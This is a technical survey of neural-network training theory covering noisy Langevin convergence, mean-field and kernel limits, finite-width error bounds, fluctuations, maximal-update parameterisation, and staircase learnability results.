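In October 2026, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues proved in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that noisy training converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the noise level. Their networks have finite width and any fixed number of layers. They show that training preserves a useful property of the random initial weights, rather than analyzing how fast the weights approach their Gibbs distribution.

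Let $p_t$ be the distribution of the whole network's weights at time $t$, and let $1/\beta$ be the noise level. Tsipory and colleagues choose the weight decay to match the Gaussian initial distribution $p_0$. Training then never increases

$$\mathbb E_{p_t}[L]+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|p_0),$$

which plays the role of free energy in the second law of thermodynamics. The divergence is zero at the start and the loss is never negative, so $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|p_0)\le\beta\,\mathbb E_{p_0}[L]$ at all times. More noise means a smaller $\beta$ and hence a tighter bound. The paper uses a stronger version of this inequality to show that events with exponentially small probability at the start remain unlikely throughout training.

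The training loss shrinks exponentially towards a positive floor as long as the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix with entries $K_t(x_i,x_j)$ stays large enough. With $n$ examples and standard weight scaling, the floor falls below a target $\epsilon$ in a network with one hidden layer if $\beta$ is of order $n/\epsilon$ and the width is at least of order $\beta n$, up to logarithms. Deeper networks need $\beta$ of order $n^2/\epsilon$. For fixed $\epsilon$, the required width is therefore about $n^2$ with one hidden layer and $n^3$ for deeper networks.

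The theorem replaces the log-Sobolev assumption with several others:

- The activation is smooth and zero at the origin, and it is bounded in the last hidden layer. Tanh qualifies but the ReLU doesn't.
- The inputs have equal length and are different enough for a related kernel matrix to be positive definite at the start.
- The labels are bounded but otherwise arbitrary.

Tsipory and colleagues also show that if a network with one hidden layer is sufficiently wide and the input dimension is moderate, switching off the noise after a suitable time leads to zero loss with high probability. In their experiments, noise substantially changed the direction of the network's derivatives with respect to its weights, which suggests that the hidden neurons did not stay near their initial state.

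The method does not work with mean-field scaling. Averaging the neurons makes the initial output so small that the bound requires $\beta$ to be at least of order $nN$, where $N$ is the width. But the bound also requires $N$ to be at least of order $\beta n$, which contradicts the first condition. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that the method fails because their argument preserves properties of the initial weights, whereas mean-field training relies on creating new features that depend on the labels.

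### Low noise favours few effective neurons

At any positive temperature, the optimal measure has a density and covers the whole parameter space. As the temperature falls, it concentrates where $\Psi$ is lowest. For ReLU networks, it concentrates along a finite number of directions. Shevchenko and co-authors showed in 2022 that, with a single input, the limiting function is piecewise linear and has at most three kinks between neighbouring training points. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, July 2026) extended the result to any number of inputs and also described the neurons.

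Let $z=(w,b)$ be a neuron's hidden weights and threshold. Among neurons with the same activation pattern (the list of training examples on which they are active), the potential has the form

$$\Psi=a\,(r\cdot z)+\lambda'(a^2+|z|^2),$$

where the vector $r$ depends only on the errors and inputs of the active examples. The best output weight is $a=-(r\cdot z)/(2\lambda')$, which leaves

$$\lambda'|z|^2-\frac{(r\cdot z)^2}{4\lambda'} .$$

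This expression scales with the square of $|z|$. If it were negative in some direction, larger weights would lower it without bound, so in the limit it must be non-negative. Neurons of nonzero size can remain only where the expression is zero, in directions at a fixed angle to $r$ or $-r$. These directions form round cones. Neurons that share an activation pattern fill a cone with flat sides, which can touch a round cone along a ray but cannot overlap it.

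The possible rays have at most $2P-1$ directions, where $P$ is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups (one of which may be empty). Neurons in the same direction act as a single neuron, so an infinitely wide network computes the same function as one with at most $2P-1$ neurons. No two of these effective neurons have the same activation pattern. For ten distinct training points on a line, $P=10$ and the bound is 19. For 100 points in general position in ten dimensions, the bound is about $3.5\times10^{13}$, which is far too large to explain why real networks might be simple.

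The kinks can lie away from the training points. Suppose the two inputs are $c$ and $-c$ and have the same label, much as in the toy problem. Liang and colleagues show that the limiting function has no kinks if $c<1$, and can have them only at $\pm1/c$ if $c\ge1$. For inputs at $\pm10$, any kinks are therefore at $\pm0.1$. The weight decay here also penalises thresholds, unlike the penalty in the earlier formula for functions of one variable.

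The theorem requires positive weight decay, and the result about directions assumes that the optimal measures converge in $W_2$ as the noise vanishes. The theorem also applies in a limit where the width goes to infinity first, then the training time, and then the noise goes to zero. The guaranteed training time grows exponentially as the noise vanishes, so the theorem doesn't show that a network reaches the collapsed state in a practical time. However, Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU neurons on two-dimensional inputs in one experiment, using stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, and the hidden weights and thresholds did align along a small number of directions.

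## How closely does a finite network follow the infinite-width limit?

A network of $N$ randomly drawn neurons starts with an output about $1/\sqrt N$ away from that of the infinite network. Training can then magnify this gap or shrink it. The general error bounds allow the gap to grow exponentially over time, so they are of little use for long training runs. Two newer lines of work avoid this exponential growth in the bounds, one by adding noise and the other by using the fact that the loss decreases during training.

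### Propagation of chaos and the coupling argument

At initialisation the neurons are independent, a state that probabilists call chaos. Training makes them dependent, because each neuron's updates depend on the network's output, to which all the neurons contribute. Propagation of chaos means that this dependence vanishes as the network widens, so that for any fixed $k$, the joint distribution of $k$ neurons at time $t$ approaches that of $k$ independent draws from $\rho_t$. Arnese and Lacker (2026) recall in *Sharp Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Langevin Dynamics, Control, and Games* that this is equivalent to convergence of the empirical measure to $\rho_t$, but that a sharp rate for one does not readily give a sharp rate for the other.

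The classical proof gives each real neuron $\theta_i$ an imaginary copy $\bar\theta_i$. The copy starts at the same point but moves downhill on the potential of the infinite network, $\Psi(\cdot\,;\rho_t)$. Copies don't influence each other, so they stay independent, and at time $t$ they are $N$ independent draws from $\rho_t$. It remains to bound the gap between each neuron and its copy. Their velocities differ for three reasons:

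1. The neuron and its copy are at different points, where the slope of the potential differs. If the slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, this contributes at most $M$ times the gap.
2. The other real neurons have also moved away from their copies, which changes the potential. This contributes at most $M$ times the average gap.
3. Even with all gaps at zero, $N$ copies are only a sample from $\rho_t$. This contributes a sampling error of at most $B/\sqrt N$ for some constant $B$.

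The largest gap $\delta$ therefore grows at a rate of at most $2M\delta+B/\sqrt N$. Grönwall's inequality turns such a bound on the growth rate into a bound on the quantity itself:

$$\delta(t)\le\frac{B}{2M\sqrt N}\,\bigl(e^{2Mt}-1\bigr).$$

For stochastic gradient descent with step size $s$, Mei and colleagues proved in 2018 that the risk of the finite network stays within

$$C\,e^{CT}\sqrt{\max(1/N,\,s)}\;\Bigl[\sqrt{D+\log(N/s)}+z\Bigr]$$

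of the infinite-width prediction up to time $T$, with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$. Here $D$ is the number of parameters per neuron, and $C$ depends on the bounds assumed for the neurons and the potentials.

### What the exponential costs

To keep the bound at the same level for longer, the width must grow like $e^{2CT}$, ignoring logarithms, and the step size must shrink by the same factor. With $C=1$:

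| Training time $T$ | Growth of the error bound | Extra width to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | $4.9\times10^8$ |
| 20 | $4.9\times10^8$ | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |

With a million neurons, $e^{T}/\sqrt N$ stays below 1 until $T\approx6.9$, and doubling that time requires a trillion neurons. Mei and colleagues don't expect a better bound at this level of generality, because their assumptions allow unstable dynamics.

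In the toy problem, instability magnifies the sampling error. In the signed-square version, suppose each weight starts at $-1$ with probability 1% and at $+1$ otherwise. A network of 10,000 neurons then has about 100 negative weights, give or take 10. If it has 110, its output on the input $-1$ starts at 0.011 instead of 0.010. When the infinite network reaches 0.5, the finite one is at 0.524, so the gap has grown 24-fold. After that, both outputs approach 1 and the gap disappears. The bound from Grönwall's inequality doesn't capture this recovery because it uses the fastest possible growth rate throughout.

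Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, improved the dependence on dimension. For networks with fixed output weights, their bound is

$$K e^{KT}\Bigl[\frac{\sqrt{\log N}+z}{\sqrt N}+\bigl(\sqrt{D+\log N}+z\bigr)\sqrt s\,\Bigr].$$

With 10,000 parameters per neuron, the 2018 bound requires far more than 10,000 neurons. The width required by the new bound depends only on $T$ and on $K$, which measures the regularity of the neurons and the data. $K$ can grow with the dimension, but it doesn't for the Gaussian clouds discussed earlier. The step size must still be well below $1/D$.

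The 2019 paper also allows trained, unbounded output weights if the activation is bounded. These weights can grow during training and make the hidden weights move faster, so the exponential factor in the bound becomes $e^{KT^3}$. With $K=1$ and $T=3$, that is about $5\times10^{11}$ instead of about 20. If training also includes noise, no fixed limit on the output weights holds with certainty. The bound then grows like an exponential of an exponential and depends on the dimension again.

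### Bounds for all time with noise

Noise can make a network forget its earlier errors. The infinite network converges to the Gibbs distribution $\rho_*$ of the previous section, and a noisy network of $N$ neurons converges to a stationary distribution of its own, with density proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac N\lambda\,L(\rho_N)\Bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is the noise level and $L$ includes weight decay. If this distribution is close to $N$ independent draws from $\rho_*$, and if the finite network approaches it at a rate that doesn't fall with $N$, the error stays small at late times too.

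The rate is harder to establish because it depends on a log-Sobolev inequality for all $N$ neurons jointly. The standard perturbation argument gives a constant that deteriorates exponentially with width, because of the factor $N$ in the exponent. Chewi, Nitanda and Zhang (2024), in *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality*, prove the inequality with a constant that is independent of $N$. They construct a map that carries a Gaussian onto the stationary distribution and stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. The Gaussian satisfies the inequality with a constant that does not depend on dimension, and the map worsens that constant by at most the square of the stretching factor.

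Their proof uses propagation of chaos. If the neurons were exactly independent, the constant would not depend on $N$, so the proof has to show that they are close enough to independent under the stationary distribution. The result covers ReLU neurons with fixed output weights, but the slope of the loss must be bounded, which excludes the squared loss. The bound is singly exponential in the strength of the data term, while an earlier version was doubly exponential. Its exponent still grows like $1/\lambda^2$ as the noise falls, compared with $1/\lambda$ for the exponent of the infinite-width bound in the previous section.

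Other papers bound the error directly. Glasgow and Bruna cite a 2022 result by Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu that the error of noisy mean-field training is of order $1/N$ at all times.

Arnese and Lacker show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of $k$ neurons and that of $k$ independent draws from $\rho_t$ is exactly of order $(k/N)^2$. Coupling gives a bound of only order $k/N$ on the squared Wasserstein distance. For two neurons in a network of 1,000, these orders are $4\times10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-3}$. A neuron can thus be about $1/\sqrt N$ away from its copy in the coupling while its distribution differs from $\rho_t$ by much less. Lacker had already proved this rate for particles that interact in pairs, as neurons do through $U$ under the squared loss. The new theorem also covers the more general interactions that other losses produce, provided these interactions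 are smooth enough.

The constants in this theorem grow exponentially with the length of the time interval. A version that holds for all time requires strong displacement convexity and weak interaction between the particles. Two-layer networks usually lack strong displacement convexity, and linear convexity doesn't replace it here.

### Bounds for all time without noise

For noiseless training, Glasgow and Bruna (in a version dated November 2026) look more closely at how the gaps evolve. Write $\Delta_i=\theta_i-\bar\theta_i$. To first order in the gaps,

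$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt}=-\nabla^2\Psi(\bar\theta_i;\rho_t)\,\Delta_i-\frac1N\sum_jH_{ij}\,\Delta_j+e_i,\qquad H_{ij}=\nabla_\theta\nabla_{\theta'}U(\bar\theta_i,\bar\theta_j).$$

The first term amplifies a gap wherever the potential curves downwards. The second term damps the gaps when they jointly change the network's output, because training pushes the output back. The matrix of the $H_{ij}$ is positive semidefinite, since $\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\Delta_i^\top H_{ij}\Delta_j$ is the mean squared change in output that the gaps cause. The last term, $e_i$, is the sampling error, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$.

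Grönwall's inequality in its basic form ignores the damping and treats the amplification as constant. But the amplification fades as the network learns. Let $\ell_t$ be the excess loss of the infinite network, meaning its expected squared error beyond that of the best predictor. The curvature of $\Psi$ is an average of the remaining error times the curvature of a neuron's output, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most $C\sqrt{\ell_t}$. The amplification up to time $t$ is therefore at most

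$$\exp\Bigl(C\int_0^t\sqrt{\ell_s}\,ds\Bigr)$$

instead of $e^{Ct}$, and it stays bounded forever if

$$S=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\ell_t}\,dt<\infty .$$

For a power law $\ell_t\approx t^{-c}$, this requires $c>2$. With $C=1$, the amplification never exceeds 7.4 for $\ell_t=(1+t)^{-3}$, but for $\ell_t=(1+t)^{-1}$ the bound is about 70 million at $t=100$.

Bounded amplification isn't enough, because the sampling error keeps adding to the gaps, and this argument alone gives a bound that grows like $t/\sqrt N$. The weights may in fact drift far apart, but mostly in directions that hardly affect the output. Consider a single gap $X$ with weak damping $h$ and a constant push:

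$$\frac{dX}{dt}=-hX+\varepsilon\sqrt h .$$

The drift $X$ in the weights approaches $\varepsilon/\sqrt h$, which is large if $h$ is small. The error in the output is $\sqrt h\,X$, which never exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $h=0.0001$, the drift in the weights approaches 1, but the output error is at most 0.01. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the difference in outputs, which is weaker than showing that the measures are close.

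The first-order equation is reliable only until about $t=N^{1/6}$, after which the terms it neglects may become too large. By then both networks are close to the target, and gradient descent never increases either one's loss, so they stay close to the target and therefore to each other.

In $d$ dimensions and up to logarithms, the resulting bound on the mean squared difference in outputs, at all times, is

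$$\Bigl(\frac{A\,d}{N}\Bigr)^{\min(c,6)/6},$$

where $A$ depends on the loss curve and the regularity of the problem. If the loss falls at least as fast as $t^{-6}$, doubling the width halves the bound. At $t^{-3}$ it takes four times the width, and just above the threshold of $t^{-2}$ it takes eight. Similar bounds hold for a finite number of examples and a positive step size.

In many high-dimensional problems, the loss stays flat for a burn-in period before it starts to fall, and $A$ is exponential in the length of that period. For a burn-in of $\log d$, Glasgow and Bruna conclude that a width polynomial in $d$ is enough, but the exponent in their corollary is at least 20. For $d=128$, $d^{20}$ is already about $10^{42}$, so the bound is too large to help choose a width in practice.

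The exponential returns when the burn-in period is longer. A 2025 paper by Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, which introduced the equation for the gaps, dealt with some of these cases. According to the later paper, the 2025 analysis improves on Grönwall's bound when training time is polynomial in $d$. Its main examples are targets $g(u_*\cdot x)$ for which neurons receive only a weak initial signal about the direction $u_*$. The 2025 paper also found that propagation of chaos can fail if both layers train and the weights grow exponentially.

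The condition on $S$ also requires the flow to converge in $W_2$ to a measure that represents the target exactly, which excludes the hard targets of Na and Yang. It is stronger than Chizat and Bach's convergence assumption because it specifies a speed of convergence. The theorem assumes a smooth activation and fixed output weights, although Glasgow and Bruna expect it to extend to trained output weights.

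Their experiments test whether real loss curves satisfy the condition. They trained both layers of a ReLU network with 32,768 neurons, as a stand-in for the infinite network, on four targets of increasing smoothness, each depending on one input coordinate. With 128 input dimensions, $\int\sqrt{\ell_t}\,dt$ levelled off for all four by time 512, at higher values for the rougher targets. With two input dimensions, it kept growing for the roughest target, for which a separate local analysis predicts that the loss decays as about $t^{-2}$, the threshold for the integral to converge. In further low-dimensional examples, a target built from a singular measure violated the condition even though training reached the global minimum. These results suggest that the condition often holds for smooth synthetic targets, but the theorem does not cover ReLU networks, and the loss in many practical tasks falls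 more slowly than $t^{-2}$, as Glasgow and Bruna acknowledge.

### Fluctuations around the limit

Error bounds give the largest possible deviation from the limit, while a central limit theorem gives the distribution of the deviations. For a wide network at a fixed time,

$$f_N(x)\approx f(x;\rho_t)+\frac1{\sqrt N}\,G_t(x),$$

where $G_t(x)$ is Gaussian with mean zero. In the toy example above, let $p$ be the probability of a negative initial weight and $m$ the infinite network's output on the input $-1$. The standard deviation of the finite network's output is then about

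$$\frac{m(1-m)}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}} .$$

For $p=0.01$ and $N=10{,}000$, it rises from 0.001 at the start to 0.025 at $m=\tfrac12$ and then falls to zero.

Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2024), in *Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem*, prove such a theorem for the whole course of stochastic gradient descent, replacing several steps they found unsatisfactory in an earlier proof by Sirignano and Spiliopoulos. They also allow noise of size $N^{-\beta}$ in each update. A unit of training time contains $N$ steps, so the noise adds a total variance of order $N^{1-2\beta}$ to each weight. At $\beta=\tfrac12$ this variance remains in the limit and gives the Langevin dynamics of the previous section. For larger $\beta$ it tends to zero, but at finite $N$ the noise still shifts averages over the neurons by an amount of order $N^{1-2\beta}$. This shift is smaller than the fluctuations only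 if $\beta>\tfrac34$, which is exactly the range in which the theorem holds. At $\beta=\tfrac34$, they give an example in which the variance grows without bound during training.

The 2024 theorem characterises the fluctuations only through an equation, but Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026) derive an explicit formula for the fluctuations' covariance in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*. The covariance has two parts, one from the random initial weights and one from the random choice of examples. Larger batches reduce the second part. Computing both parts requires solving, backwards in time, an equation that tracks how a small earlier change in a neuron would affect the final output.

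The formula was proposed as an alternative to deep ensembles that needs less computation. Deep ensembles estimate uncertainty by training several networks from different starting weights and comparing their predictions. The demonstration is a regression with one input and uses a single very wide network to approximate $\rho_t$. The estimated standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ at every input, including inputs far from the data. If $G_t(x)$ has a standard deviation of 2, for example, the prediction of a 400-neuron network has a standard deviation of 0.1 at $x$. This measures how much a prediction would vary between training runs, which can be small even when the prediction is wrong.

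*Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (Descours and Lacour, 2026) extends the formula to quantities that are not linear in the measure, such as the loss. To first order, a fluctuation in the measure changes the loss by the integral of $\Psi$ against that fluctuation. At an exact fit $\Psi$ is zero everywhere, so the loss deviates from its infinite-width limit only at order $1/N$.

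These theorems fix the training time and let the width grow. In 2020, Chen, Rotskoff, Bruna and Vanden-Eijnden showed that the fluctuations stay bounded on average as training time goes to infinity, if the loss falls like $t^{-4}$. But their result takes the width to infinity first, so it gives no guarantee for a particular finite network late in training. Glasgow and Bruna's bound holds at finite width, but it requires the loss to fall like $t^{-6}$ for an error of order $1/N$.

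### When the limit is a poor guide

A narrow network may start with no neuron in a region where one is necessary for training to succeed. If 1% of the initial weights are negative, the infinite toy network always reaches the global minimum. A network of 100 neurons has no negative weight with probability $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, so more than a third of such networks stay at a loss of $\tfrac12$ forever. With 1,000 neurons, the probability of having no negative weight falls to about 1 in 23,000. In high dimension, the useful region may contain an exponentially small share of the initial mass, and the width needed to place a neuron there is roughly the inverse of that share.

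The limit also gives little information about networks in which individual neurons specialise. Suppose that a target consists of ten features and that each neuron independently ends up representing one at random. Any given feature would then be missing with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ in a network of ten neurons and $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$ in a network of 50. Real neurons cover the features more reliably than this because similar neurons repel each other, and in Safran and Shamir's experiments two extra neurons were enough. Without the extra neurons, runs at the same width ended in different minima, whereas the limit gives every run the same loss curve.

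Long saddles are difficult because the time of escape depends on tiny differences. Suppose that deviations near a saddle grow like $e^{\kappa t}$. An infinite network that starts exactly on the saddle never leaves. In a finite network, the sampling error of $1/\sqrt N$ reaches order 1 after a time of about

$$\frac{\log N}{2\kappa},$$

which is 69 for a million neurons and $\kappa=0.1$. The finite network then moves on to a lower loss while the infinite one remains where it started. Widening the network only postpones the disagreement, and each doubling of the delay requires squaring the width.

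## How does the mean-field limit differ from the kernel limit?

The mean-field limit comes from multiplying the sum over neurons by $1/N$. If the factor is $1/\sqrt N$ instead, each neuron moves less and less as the network widens, and training becomes regression with a fixed kernel. Convergence is much easier to prove in this kernel limit, but the hidden neurons don't adapt to the target.

### How far each neuron has to move

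Write the output as $f(x)=c_N\sum_i\sigma(x;\theta_i)$ and suppose that training has to raise it by $\Delta$ at some input. Let $g$ be the typical slope of a neuron's output with respect to its parameters. A neuron that moves a distance $\delta$ uphill raises $f$ by about $c_N\,g\,\delta$. If all $N$ neurons do this, the total is $N$ times as large, so each one has to move

$$\delta=\frac{\Delta}{N\,c_N\,g}.$$

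With $c_N=1/N$, this distance is $\Delta/g$ at every width. With $c_N=1/\sqrt N$, it is $\Delta/(g\sqrt N)$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. For 10,000 neurons and $\Delta=g=1$, the distance is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

With the $1/\sqrt N$ scaling, the network's initial output stays of order 1 as $N$ grows. Randomly initialised neurons have outputs of both signs, which mostly cancel, so their sum is only of order $\sqrt N$. Training moves the neurons in a coordinated way, so their $N$ small changes add up.

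Short movements also make the network almost linear in its weights. Curvature changes each neuron's output by a further amount of order $\delta^2$, which adds up to order $N c_N\delta^2$, or $1/(N c_N)$, over the whole network. This correction vanishes as $N$ grows if $c_N$ falls more slowly than $1/N$. For example, it is of order $1/\sqrt N$ when $c_N = 1/\sqrt N$. In the borderline case, $c_N = 1/N$, it stays of order 1.

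### The neural tangent kernel and lazy training

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018. For a network with weights $W$, it is

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_W f(x)\cdot\nabla_W f(x'),$$

and it measures how much a gradient step on example $x'$ changes the output at $x$. For a wide two-layer network with factor $1/\sqrt N$ and no thresholds, the law of large numbers gives

$$K_0(x,x')=\mathbb E\bigl[\varphi(w\cdot x)\,\varphi(w\cdot x')\bigr]+(x\cdot x')\,\mathbb E\bigl[a^2\varphi'(w\cdot x)\,\varphi'(w\cdot x')\bigr],$$

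where the average is over the random initial weights. The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden weights.

This is the initial value of the kernel $K_t$ from the mean-field equation for the output. In the kernel limit the neurons barely move, so $K_t$ stays at $K_0$ and the errors on the training examples obey a linear equation. If the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on those examples is $\lambda_{\min}>0$, the errors shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_{\min}t}$. Convergence therefore follows from linear algebra, while the general mean-field theorems have to assume it.

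Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this behaviour is not specific to neural networks. They call training lazy if the model stays close to its linearisation around the initial weights,

$$f(x;W)\approx f(x;W_0)+\nabla_W f(x;W_0)\cdot(W-W_0),$$

until training stops. The linearised model is still a nonlinear function of $x$, but only the coefficients of fixed features change. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the gradients $\nabla_W f$ have changed much. For the squared loss, a sufficient condition is that

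$$\frac{\text{initial error}\times\text{size of the second derivative of }f}{(\text{size of the first derivative of }f)^2}$$

is much smaller than 1, with both derivatives taken with respect to the weights. Multiplying the model by a large number $s$ multiplies both derivatives by $s$, so the ratio falls like $1/s$, provided that the initial error stays bounded. Almost any smooth model can therefore be made lazy if its output starts near zero.

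### A scale factor between the two limits

Since $1/\sqrt N=\sqrt N\cdot(1/N)$, we can go from the mean-field limit to the kernel limit by multiplying the averaged output by a scale $s$ and increasing $s$ from 1 to $\sqrt N$. We also divide the loss by $s^2$ to keep the training speed comparable. Chizat and colleagues prove that, for a fixed training time and an initial output of zero, the weights move a distance of order $1/s$ and the output differs from the linearised model's by order $1/s$.

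The linear network with one input and one output, for which we found an explicit convergence rate earlier, shows the whole transition. Each neuron has an incoming weight $u$ and an outgoing weight $v$, initially independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has infinite width and multiplies its input by $sR$, where $R$ is the average of $uv$, and the target slope is $\beta$. The tangent kernel at input 1 is the average of $u^2+v^2$, which starts at 2. Training stretches $u+v$ by some factor $e^{m}$ and shrinks $u-v$ by the same factor. This gives $R=\sinh(2m)$ and a kernel of $2\cosh(2m)$. At the end of training $R=\beta/s$, so the kernel has grown to

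$$2\sqrt{1+\beta^2/s^2}.$$

For $\beta=3$:

| Scale $s$ | Growth of $u+v$ in each neuron | Final kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 6.32 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 1.015 | 2.0009 |

The first row is the mean-field limit. The last row uses the scale that $1/\sqrt N$ would give with 10,000 neurons, and its kernel is effectively constant. All three networks fit the target.

Larger initial weights have a similar effect, because multiplying all of a ReLU network's initial weights by $\lambda$ multiplies its output by $\lambda^2$, which makes training lazier if the initial output is zero. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari observed in 2019 that the two limits also occur on different time scales of the same equation. With a large $s$, the output reaches the target after the measure has moved only slightly, so kernel training corresponds to the beginning of a mean-field flow.

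### Maximal-update parameterisation

The output factor, the size of the initial weights and the learning rate can all depend on width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, consider all schemes in which these quantities are powers of the width, except those in which training diverges or the output never changes. Every remaining scheme either changes the last hidden layer's activations during training or has a kernel limit, but not both.

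The default initialisation in common software leads to a kernel limit. The output weights start at order $1/\sqrt N$, and the learning rate has to fall like $1/N$ to prevent a blow-up. Maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, rescales the layers so that every weight changes as much as it can without causing a blow-up. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) describes it as the only scheme of this kind, up to equivalence, with maximal stable feature learning.

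With one hidden layer, μP is mean-field scaling in different notation. In both, the hidden weights start at order 1 and the output weights, including the factor in front of the sum, start at order $1/N$. Both multiply the gradient step by $N$ for the hidden weights and divide it by $N$ for the output weights. They differ only in how they split these powers of $N$ among the initial weights, the multipliers and the learning rate. In deeper networks, μP also specifies how to scale the matrices between hidden layers, which the averaging formula doesn't cover.

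When Yang and Hu trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to $1/N$ under the default scheme but stayed constant under μP. Their theorem assumes a training time that doesn't grow with width. It also describes only the infinite-width limit, and networks of ordinary width do learn features under the default scheme.

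A complete theory of μP would also have to cover finite data and training time. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under $\mu$P* (2026) points out that existing results on μP, mean-field gradient flow and Langevin dynamics don't by themselves combine into a theorem that covers both.

### The functions each limit favours

Suppose that only the output weights train in the kernel limit, and that neuron $i$, with hidden weights $v_i$ drawn from $\tau$, changes its output weight by $p(v_i)/\sqrt N$. The output then changes by

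$$\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_i\frac{p(v_i)}{\sqrt N}\,\varphi_{v_i}(x)\;\to\;\int p(v)\,\varphi_v(x)\,\tau(dv),$$

and the total squared change in the weights approaches $\int p^2\,d\tau$. This is the squared penalty that defines the Hilbert space $\mathcal F_2$. Gradient descent on the linearised model converges to the exact fit that requires the smallest squared change in the weights, so it finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. Training the hidden weights as well adds the second term of the kernel and enlarges the space, but it remains a Hilbert space fixed by the initial distribution.

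Mean-field training can represent a single ReLU neuron with a small $\mathcal F_1$ norm by moving mass onto that neuron's weights, whereas $\mathcal F_2$ generally excludes such a function. With weight decay, the global minima balance the loss against the $\mathcal F_1$ norm. Without weight decay, a perfect fit needn't have a small norm, and results of this kind depend on the loss and the initialisation. For classification, Chizat and Bach showed in 2020 that mean-field training can lead to a maximum-margin classifier that doesn't depend on the ambient dimension if the labels depend on only a few directions.

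The contrast resembles the one between squared and absolute-value penalties in regression. Yang and Hu recall a toy model from earlier work in which training from large initial weights implicitly minimises an $\ell_2$ norm, and training from small ones an $\ell_1$ norm. According to *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026), even the lasso, which is linear regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty, learns features under a suitable definition if it correctly selects the relevant inputs.

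### Learning a staircase from $d$ examples

A sharp separation between the regimes comes from Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*. Each of the $d$ inputs is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the target depends on a few of them, $z_1,z_2,\dots$, whose positions are unknown. Consider the two targets

$$h_1=z_1z_2z_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_2=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3 .$$

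Any method that fits coefficients of fixed features, including every kernel method, needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn either target, $h_1$ or $h_2$. Mean-field stochastic gradient descent learns $h_2$ from a number of examples proportional to $d$, but it can't learn $h_1$ from that many.

To see why, let $u_i$ be a neuron's weight on $z_i$. Each $u_i$ starts at about $1/\sqrt d$, which is zero in the limit. While the network's output is still small, and ignoring the other inputs,

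$$\frac{du_i}{dt}\approx a\,\mathbb E\bigl[h(z)\,\varphi'(u\cdot z)\,z_i\bigr].$$

For $h_1$, the right-hand side at $u=0$ is $a\varphi'(0)\,\mathbb E[z_1z_2z_3z_i]$, which is zero for every $i$, so no weight starts to move. For $h_2$, the term $z_1$ makes $u_1$ grow at once. Once $u_1$ is nonzero, the term $z_1z_2$ makes $u_2$ grow at a rate proportional to $\varphi''(0)\,u_1$, and then $z_1z_2z_3$ makes $u_3$ grow at a rate proportional to $\varphi'''(0)\,u_1u_2$. If $a$ and these derivatives of $\varphi$ at zero all equal 1, the three weights initially grow like $t$, $t^2/2$ and $t^4/8$.

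Abbe and colleagues turn this into a general condition that the products in the target can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new variable. In their setting, the condition is necessary for learning from order $d$ examples and sufficient for almost every choice of nonzero coefficients. Exceptions include $z_1+z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_4$. Swapping $z_1$ with $z_2$ and $z_3$ with $z_4$ leaves this target unchanged, and the symmetry prevents the network from learning which variables appear in the same product.

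With $d=1000$, the lower bound for kernels is proportional to the number of ways to choose three inputs, which is about $1.7\times10^8$. The bound for the network is a constant times 1,000, but the constant could be enormous because the error estimate in the proof contains a factor $e^{K T^7}$ for training time $T$. The proof of learnability also assumes that the hidden weights are trained first and the output weights afterwards. In simulations with only 100 inputs and 100 neurons, ordinary training of both layers on a four-term staircase closely followed the predicted curve.

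The failure on $h_1$ is consistent with the earlier result that noisy mean-field training learns sparse parities from about $d$ examples. That result allows exponentially many steps, whereas here the training time stays bounded as $d$ grows.

### Experiments, and cases that favour fixed features

Chizat and colleagues compared the output factors $1/N$ and $1/\sqrt N$ by training student networks of increasing width on examples from a three-neuron ReLU teacher in 100 dimensions. The test error of wide students stayed close to zero with $1/N$, but with $1/\sqrt N$ it was high and increased with width.

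They also tested deep image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Multiplying the output of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, by increasingly large factors lowered its accuracy until it levelled off. A second experiment used wider networks and a factor of $10^7$ for the linearised versions:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
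| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

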